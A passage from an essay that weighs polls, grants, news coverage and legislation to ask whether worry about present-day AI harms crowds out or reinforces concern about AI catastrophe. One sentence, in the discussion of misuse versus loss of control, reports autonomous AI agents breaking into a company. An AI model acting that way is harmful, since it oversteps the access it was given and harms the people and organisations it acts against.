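The results are closer when the answers mean similar things. In the Politico poll, 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain", and in the ABC poll, 33% chose "high". Newspapers tend to report the larger totals. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarised the Politico result as about two-thirds warning of moderate risk, when 26% had chosen moderate risk and 37% had chosen a stronger answer.

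*Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises YouGov's own question for not making clear whether people should take into account how likely they think extinction is. This ambiguity matters less for a trend than for a single poll, provided people read the question the same way each time.

Quinnipiac also made people choose which concerned them more, and 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, let people say they worried about both. Most worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

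The question separates misuse from loss of control, not present-day harms from catastrophe, so the 52% doesn't measure how many people care more about present-day harms than about catastrophe. Misuse could be catastrophic if a terrorist used AI to design a virus, and AI agents acting autonomously have already broken into a company.

Respondents to the AP-NORC poll could rate both concerns as important without choosing between them. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom AP interviewed, seems to have worried about both. He said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*.

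Few comparable trends are available outside the United States, but a Russian poll from November 2026 helps show whether concern depends on American party politics. The pollster Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults whether fears of AI slipping out of human control were justified. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59% thought the fears were definitely or probably justified and 31% thought them exaggerated. Older Russians were the most likely to share the fears, whereas in the AP-NORC poll Americans under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than those over 60. Concern about losing control can evidently be widespread without a dispute between Democrats and Republicans, although such a dispute could still increase it.

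### One feeling about AI, or several

Concern about extinction and concern about deepfakes both rose in spring 2025, and over three years liberals became more concerned about both AI in general and extinction. One explanation is that AI worries are complements, meaning that more concern about one risk tends to go with more concern about others. The LessWrong commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this view. The pattern would count as amplification if each worry increases the other.

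The common-cause explanation does not require any such influence. People may have an overall feeling about AI and rely on it whenever a pollster asks about a risk. Someone who dislikes AI will then say she is worried about jobs, deepfakes and extinction, much as a voter who dislikes a politician will rate him poorly on honesty, competence and manners.

A simple model shows how far this could go. Let *G* be a person's general feeling about AI, *P* her concern about present-day harms and *C* her concern about catastrophe, all measured in standard deviations:

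*P* = *a* × *G* + other influences on *P*

*C* = *b* × *G* + other influences on *C*

If the other influences are unrelated to *G* and to each other, the correlation between *P* and *C* is *a* × *b*. When *a* and *b* are both 0.71, it is about 0.5, roughly the correlation Gruetzemacher and colleagues found between financial and catastrophic AI risks. A general feeling could therefore account for nearly all of that correlation, even if no worry affected another.

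Distrust of AI companies is an obvious candidate for *G*, because a person who thinks the companies are reckless has a reason to expect both unsafe chatbots and future AI that can't be controlled. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell as the belief that AI does more harm than good rose.

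The national totals can't confirm this, however, because they don't show whether people who distrust the companies are more concerned than the rest. With 74% distrusting the leaders and 73% concerned about human survival, about 54% would hold both views even if the two were unrelated (0.74 × 0.73). Bullock and colleagues' 2023 correlation between trust and perceived risk is better evidence of a link than any of the newer totals.

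Economic grievance is another possible explanation. In the CBS poll, people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Fear of losing work might have soured them on the whole technology, though people who already disliked AI could also be quicker to blame it for job losses. In YouGov's polls, concern about losing one's own job stayed at 34% or 35% from 2023 to 2025, while concern about extinction fell and then recovered, so worry about one's own job can't explain much of the change in concern about extinction. Income made little difference in the ABC poll, where similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of AI increasing inequality. Grievance on behalf of other people or the country might still be an explanation.

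A single feeling about AI, as a common cause, would explain much of the polling, but not all of it. Annenberg's two surveys in 2026 included 1,241 people who answered both. Between the surveys, opposition to new data centres in respondents' areas rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to affect the country negatively went from 42% to 40%, a change within the margin of error. If a general feeling about AI drove both answers, both should have moved. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* similarly describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing". Data centres may be a special case, since people object to their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills, and can do so while feeling neutral about AI.

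Knowledge of AI also seems to affect the two kinds of concern differently. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. Yet in Annenberg's survey, the people who used AI most had generally heard the most about it and were the least negative about its effect on the country. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but if people who know AI well tend to like it more and fear extinction more, dislike of AI alone can't explain their fear.

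Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis supports the same conclusion. Answers about immediate and existential risks formed two groups, but they should have formed one if all AI worries came from a single feeling. This rules out only the extreme version of the common-cause view. In the model above, the answers would form two groups whenever the "other influences" included something specific to each kind of risk, such as an interest in science fiction for extinction or experience of fraud for present-day harms.

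Surveys that follow the same people over time, like Annenberg's, could help separate amplification from a common cause. Researchers could check whether people who became more worried about deepfakes between two surveys later became more worried about extinction too, even when their trust in AI companies and general view of AI hadn't changed. But Annenberg didn't ask about deepfakes or extinction.

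### What people name and what they rate

People can also be concerned about extinction while giving it almost no priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely and didn't name AI, only about 2% thought it likely and did name AI. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but thinking extinction likely seems to have had little effect on whether people named AI as a top issue.

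That is hard to explain if people weigh risks by how bad they are. Perhaps many who answer "likely" don't quite believe it, or believe it but think politicians can't do anything about it. Either way, a story about a chatbot-linked death could raise the 27% without changing the 6%.

AI ranked much higher in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which asked about AI specifically for the first time in April 2026. Of the 1,221 respondents, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. That fear came third, and the fear that AI would harm the economy came seventh, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Chapman's respondents could report as many fears as they liked, while The Argument's had only two choices. But when YouGov had Americans rate possible causes of human extinction separately in April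 2023, at least four others concerned more people than AI did.

The same thing happens with experts. When University College London let more than 4,000 AI researchers answer in their own words, few named existential risk. Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, gave experts a list of risks in a Delphi study, in which participants see each other's answers and can then revise their own. Those experts put dangerous AI capabilities among the most severe risks.

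Neither result proves how worried AI experts are about extinction, although critics of extinction talk could cite the first and advocates the second. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, which for a researcher who builds medical software may well be bias or misinformation. A list includes dangers they wouldn't have mentioned, and when people rate how bad each danger would be, catastrophes naturally score highest. The two groups also differed, and people who study AI risks may not think like AI researchers in general.

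The two surveys also counted different things. "Dangerous capabilities" describes what an AI system could do, such as help make a weapon, while an event could fall far short of extinction and still count as a catastrophe for Saeri and colleagues. A researcher who answered an open question with "bioweapons" might have had the same danger in mind without naming existential risk.

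## Whether media, lawmakers and funders trade one concern against the other

Hearing time, front pages and grant budgets are limited, so institutions might trade one concern against the other even if individuals never do. But when AI as a whole gets more attention or money, both concerns can get more too.

### A search for distraction in 2023

*Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, seems to have been the first attempt to test the distraction hypothesis on institutions. Its author worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. The post covers the period after the spring of 2023, when the call for a pause and the statement on extinction put AI catastrophe in the news.

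President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, which suggests that talk of extinction had not distracted the White House from present-day harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts money and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, though introducing a bill takes little effort. President Trump rescinded the whole order in January 2025, including its measures on both present-day harms and catastrophic risks.

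The UK's AI Safety Summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present-day harms. That division of work is reasonable as long as somebody does deal with those harms.

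The author also used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to model how interest in 14 topics, people and organisations changed with interest in extinction from AI, holding general interest in AI constant. For ten of the 14, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in extinction, by 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. An effect of 0.3 is modest, enough to move a topic from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of its usual range.

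The author mentions copyright as the only harm that might show distraction, and notes that many copyright searches have nothing to do with AI. But the 95% interval for "AI ethics", −0.24 to −0.02, also lies entirely below zero, so the search data support the distraction hypothesis slightly more than the post's summary suggests.

The author concedes that the model is inaccurate, because it probably leaves out things that affect both kinds of search. The model also assumes that talk of extinction doesn't increase general interest in AI. The 2023 warnings surely made some people curious about AI, and if a few of them went on to read about bias, the model wouldn't account for it.

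Prominent critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers at least as quickly after the warnings as before. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, each had a sudden jump in followers at about that time. However, people may have followed them to watch the argument about extinction, in which case their larger audiences did little to help victims of wrongful arrest.

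### Grants for work on present-day harms

Funding is a better test of whether one concern is traded against the other, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. The table lists grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three groups that work on present-day harms: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Because the grants run for different lengths of time, the table gives each as a yearly average.

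| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford, DAIR | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur, Algorithmic Justice League | none listed | $250,000 |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |
| MacArthur, DAIR | $500,000 | none listed |
| Total | $1.05 million | $1.42 million |

The total rose by about a third. But the table omits a $300,000 grant that Ford made to AI for the People in 2021, because the post doesn't give its length. If that grant was for one year, the total rose by only about 5%. According to the post, foundations can take months to approve a grant, and MacArthur may have made its 2023 awards before the spring. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but they don't rule out a slow decline or show how much the groups would have received if nobody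 had mentioned extinction.

Later announcements don't suggest a decline either. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present-day harms, without saying over how long. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve people and communities. Foundations sometimes relabel money they would have spent anyway, so only their accounts would show how much of this money is new.

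The post's last comparison is with environmentalism, where concern about climate change might have distracted people from air pollution. Santosh Harish, who works on air pollution, doesn't think it did. He says rich countries turned to climate change after getting their air pollution under control, while poor countries never forgot about air pollution. The post acknowledges that deaths from air pollution could have fallen even if climate change had been a distraction.

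Commenters argued about the critics' motives and the post's wording, but not about its data. Ryan Carey suggested that some prominent critics oppose talk of extinction because a disaster that could kill everyone equally doesn't fit a story about oppression. Others replied that the same critics would support action on extreme climate change and nuclear war. Ryan Greenblatt objected that an AI takeover might not kill literally everyone. Many of the forum's readers work on catastrophic risk, so they had little reason to look hard for mistakes in a post that cleared them of causing harm.

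The author ended by doubting that the question matters much, because if everyone agreed on how large each risk was, they would mostly agree on how much attention it deserved. That may be true of the two camps' leaders, but a legislator who takes both risks seriously still has to decide which bill to bring to a vote.

### What the news covers

Extinction is a small part of news coverage of AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported a negative effect of AI. It used a language model to sort the effects into categories, and one article could fall into several.

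| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material and sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Talk of extinction did not monopolise the discussion of AI, at least by number of articles. But a count can't show which stories ran on the front page, and most of the articles the researchers tried to download were missing or behind a paywall. The model also put about 15% of the effects into a plainly wrong category in a sample that people checked by hand.

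The regional figures offer a weak test of crowding out. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of articles on existential risk, at 9.0% each, and also the highest shares on content safety, at 11.5% and 15.6%. If the two subjects competed for space, regions with more coverage of one would probably have less of the other. But the regions differ in many ways, and six regions are too few to support much of a conclusion.

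*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, used a broader category for failures and limitations of AI systems, which included 20% of American articles about AI's negative effects. In this category, left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about unreliable software, such as chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote about machines annihilating humankind. A rise in coverage of "AI safety" could therefore mean more attention to either kind of risk.

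Right-leaning outlets in the global sample mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. But liberals became much more worried about extinction between 2023 and 2026, while conservatives did not. The amount of coverage in people's preferred outlets evidently doesn't determine how worried they become.

Neither analysis follows coverage over time, which a test of displacement requires. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) tracks it using groups of words that signal danger. The share of AI articles with such language rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% afterwards, and explicit warnings became up to three times as common. Alarming coverage of AI was growing, so a story about extinction didn't have to replace one about bias, but the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

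The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tracks news reports of AI incidents. It reports that incidents are getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A presentation on the monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), also reports that coverage is rising but calls the share stable. In both accounts, coverage of present-day harms has grown no faster than other AI news, much of which is about products and investment.

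Present-day harms also compete with one another. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, including child safety, synthetic media and privacy, and finds that some themes' shares have grown while others' have declined. These shifts alone aren't evidence of displacement, because shares add up to 100% and one theme's share can't rise unless another's falls.

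*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American newspapers, found that they emphasised current effects over speculative futures. The critics' complaint about the news is therefore hard to support for recent years. Someone worried about catastrophe could more easily make the opposite complaint, although rare coverage of one subject doesn't prove that another pushed it out.

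### How to recognise a trade-off in a legislature

Laws allow a closer test, because legislatures record who sponsored a bill, who testified for it and when it changed. The table lists what one would expect to find in three places if concern about present-day harms affected action on catastrophe.

| Place | Crowding out | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| California | Lawmakers drop or weaken a frontier-AI bill because they have passed a chatbot bill | The chatbot bill's supporters also campaign for the frontier-AI bill, or the bills share provisions |
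| European Union | Negotiators accept weaker rules on advanced models in return for a ban on sexual deepfakes | Anger about deepfakes leads to stricter rules on advanced models |
| US Congress | Members treat a deepfake law as having dealt with AI | Members use hearings about victims to promote bills on frontier AI |

"Frontier AI" means the most capable models. If two bills pass or fail for separate reasons, neither label applies.

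### California's two laws

In autumn 2025 California enacted laws on both present-day AI harms and catastrophic risks. Senate Bill 243 requires companies to watch for signs that chatbot users are suicidal and refer them to help, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

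Victims' families were central to the chatbot law. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, testified at several hearings and appeared at a press conference with Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the law. In August 2025, after the Raine case became public, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the need for safeguards, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

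The sponsors of the frontier-AI law, SB 53, already had a plan for it before the public had heard of either teenager. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, a month before Garcia sued Character.AI. Newsom then appointed a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their recommendations (Economic Security Project, 2025). Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the law as the end of a multi-year campaign for AI safety.

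Newsom vetoed a frontier-AI bill before the chatbot deaths became news and signed another afterwards. The second bill was weaker than the first and based on advice he had asked for, which is enough to explain why he signed it without assuming that the deaths changed his mind. They may still have made another veto more awkward.

The chatbot bill, SB 243, did not delay the frontier-AI bill, SB 53, either. The legislature passes thousands of pages of law in a fortnight and evidently had room for both. The Senate gave final approval to SB 243 on 11 September by 33 votes to 3 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025), and to SB 53 two days later by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 first, on 29 September, and SB 243 on 13 October.

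Lawmakers weakened both bills before passing them. A September analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists the changes to SB 53. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection from contractors. For some kinds of safety incident, developers would have to report only those that caused harm. This last change matters most, because near misses can warn of a catastrophe before anyone is hurt. Developers would have wanted a smaller fine and fewer reports anyway, so these changes don't show that lawmakers weakened SB 53 because they were about to pass SB 243, which would be crowding out.

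California's chatbot bill, SB 243, gained and lost supporters as it changed. *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* (Lecher, 2025) reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, first opposed the bill and then supported it. Two advocacy groups, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight, withdrew their support because they thought Padilla had conceded too much. They backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned chatbots for children unless companies could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harming a child. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243, saying it might amount to a total ban on children using such products.

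Newsom's decision to sign the milder of two bills about the same present-day harm and veto the stricter one is the nearest thing to crowding out in California's 2025 session. He could point to the bill he signed as proof that he had acted. Weber's single-action bias would lead to a similar result, but a governor who wanted to avoid a ban had reason to veto the stricter bill anyway.

The two campaigns overlapped slightly. Senators Susan Rubio and Henry Stern coauthored the chatbot law, SB 243, and the California State Senate also lists them as coauthors of SB 1047, the vetoed bill on catastrophic risk. Five senators put their names to SB 243 and four to SB 1047. If both lists had been drawn at random from the Senate's 30 or so Democrats, they would have shared two or more names about one time in eight, so the overlap is weak evidence of a shared coalition.

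SB 53's sponsors were Encode, a youth-led group that also campaigns on deepfakes; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality. Labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill. It also created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which has little to do with extinction but appeals to people who think a few companies control too much of AI. When Economic Security California Action's director argued for SB 1047 in 2024, she spoke of the "outsized influence and unchecked power" of large technology companies. Groups with different fears could form a coalition because they distrusted the same companies, whether or not either fear increased the other.

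California's other AI laws that autumn support the same conclusion. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) describes new protections against deepfake pornography and a law that removes one defence AI developers could use when sued. Newsom also vetoed a bill on employment. In 2024 he had signed laws on current problems and vetoed one bill on catastrophe, which Swoboda and colleagues cited as evidence that concern about catastrophe does not distract from present harms. In 2025 he signed laws of both kinds and vetoed some bills on present-day harms, so his decisions seem to depend more on how much a bill requires of companies than on which danger it addresses.

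### The European Union's postponement and its ban

The EU's AI Act already covered both concerns when lawmakers amended it in 2026. The amendment, known as the Omnibus, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. It also postpones the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

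The ban can't have caused the European Commission to seek a delay, though the outcome looks like a bargain in which legislators accepted a popular ban in place of stricter rules. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Its proposal contained no such ban, and the Grok images spread only in late December and January.

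The protections for women and children might still have helped the delay pass, because a member of the European Parliament who disliked weakening the Act could more easily vote for a package that included them. Showing this would require evidence that some members would have rejected the delay on its own, such as amendments they withdrew or statements they made during the negotiations. Without that evidence, it is safest to say that lawmakers adopted the two measures together because both amended the same Act.

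Even a proven bargain would be weak evidence on whether present-day harms crowd out concern about catastrophe. High-risk systems under the Act include software that selects job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or marks exams. The delay most hurts people whom such software treats unfairly, so one present-day harm would have crowded out others. The provisions closest to catastrophic risk are the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which began to apply in August 2025.

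### A deepfake law and stalled bills in Congress

Congress's record is closer to what people worried about crowding out would expect. The Take It Down Act, which teenage victims had campaigned for, became law in May 2025 after the House approved it 409 to 2. It punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. Congress has passed no comparable law requiring developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

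Bills on frontier AI had stalled before the deepfake law passed. They would also require more of companies. Platforms already remove many kinds of illegal material, whereas a licensing or testing requirement could delay a company's most valuable product. Opposition from developers, and from lawmakers who fear falling behind China, explains why the deepfake law passed and these bills didn't, without any competition between the two concerns. To show crowding out, one would need to find lawmakers who supported a frontier-AI bill and lost interest once the deepfake law had passed, or leaders who gave that law as their reason for not bringing a frontier-AI bill to a vote.

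Some senators have acted on both concerns. On 16 September 2025, Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia testified about chatbots before a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Republican. Thirteen days later, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models to a federal programme that tests for risks including loss of control. In October, the two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children, with parents of victims beside them.

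The same senators moved between a harm to children and a possible catastrophe, which is what amplification in a legislature would look like. But this doesn't show that the testimony caused the testing bill. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licensing advanced AI models in 2023, before either boy died, so they were already interested in the subject. The families may have won them allies, but the bill hasn't passed, so it is weak evidence of that.

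### Campaigners with a common opponent

The two groups of campaigners have worked together most visibly against federal pre-emption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most such laws. The moratorium threatened state laws on both chatbots and frontier AI. Common Sense Media, Encode and a large group of state attorneys general opposed it, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn had briefly backed a compromise with the moratorium's supporters, but abandoned it partly because she thought it left children unprotected.

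Concern about children thus helped to preserve the state laws on catastrophic risk. SB 53 was still before California's legislature at the time, and Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that it could become a model for other states unless the federal government pre-empted it. Nobody in the coalition had to change their mind about extinction, because a parent could oppose the moratorium to protect a chatbot law and unintentionally protect SB 53 as well.

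In this fight, both concerns competed with faster AI development rather than with each other. The public doesn't seem to favour one kind of protection over another. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between pairs of hypothetical policies. People chose policies that put safety ahead of innovation about 12 percentage points more often, and the preference was similar whether the policy dealt with the workplace, policing or warfare. The experiment didn't ask people to choose between present-day harms and catastrophe, but it suggests that legislators could protect people from one kind of AI without using up public support for other rules.

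An alliance against a common opponent can weaken if the opponent makes exceptions for some of its members. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many of them, but told them to leave child-safety laws alone. If Congress passed a law on those terms, chatbot laws would survive, but laws like SB 53 might not. Child-safety groups would then have to decide whether to keep fighting for laws about AI catastrophe, which isn't their main concern.

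There is little public sign so far of friction between child-safety campaigners and people who warn about human extinction from AI. The quarrel over SB 243 was about how much to concede to industry, and the angry comments under the 2023 post were mostly about academics who study bias. The campaigners have less history of conflict with the people who warn about extinction than those academics do, which may make them easier allies. But an alliance could also hurt the campaigners, because a legislator who thinks extinction is science fiction may take a chatbot bill less seriously if its supporters mention it.
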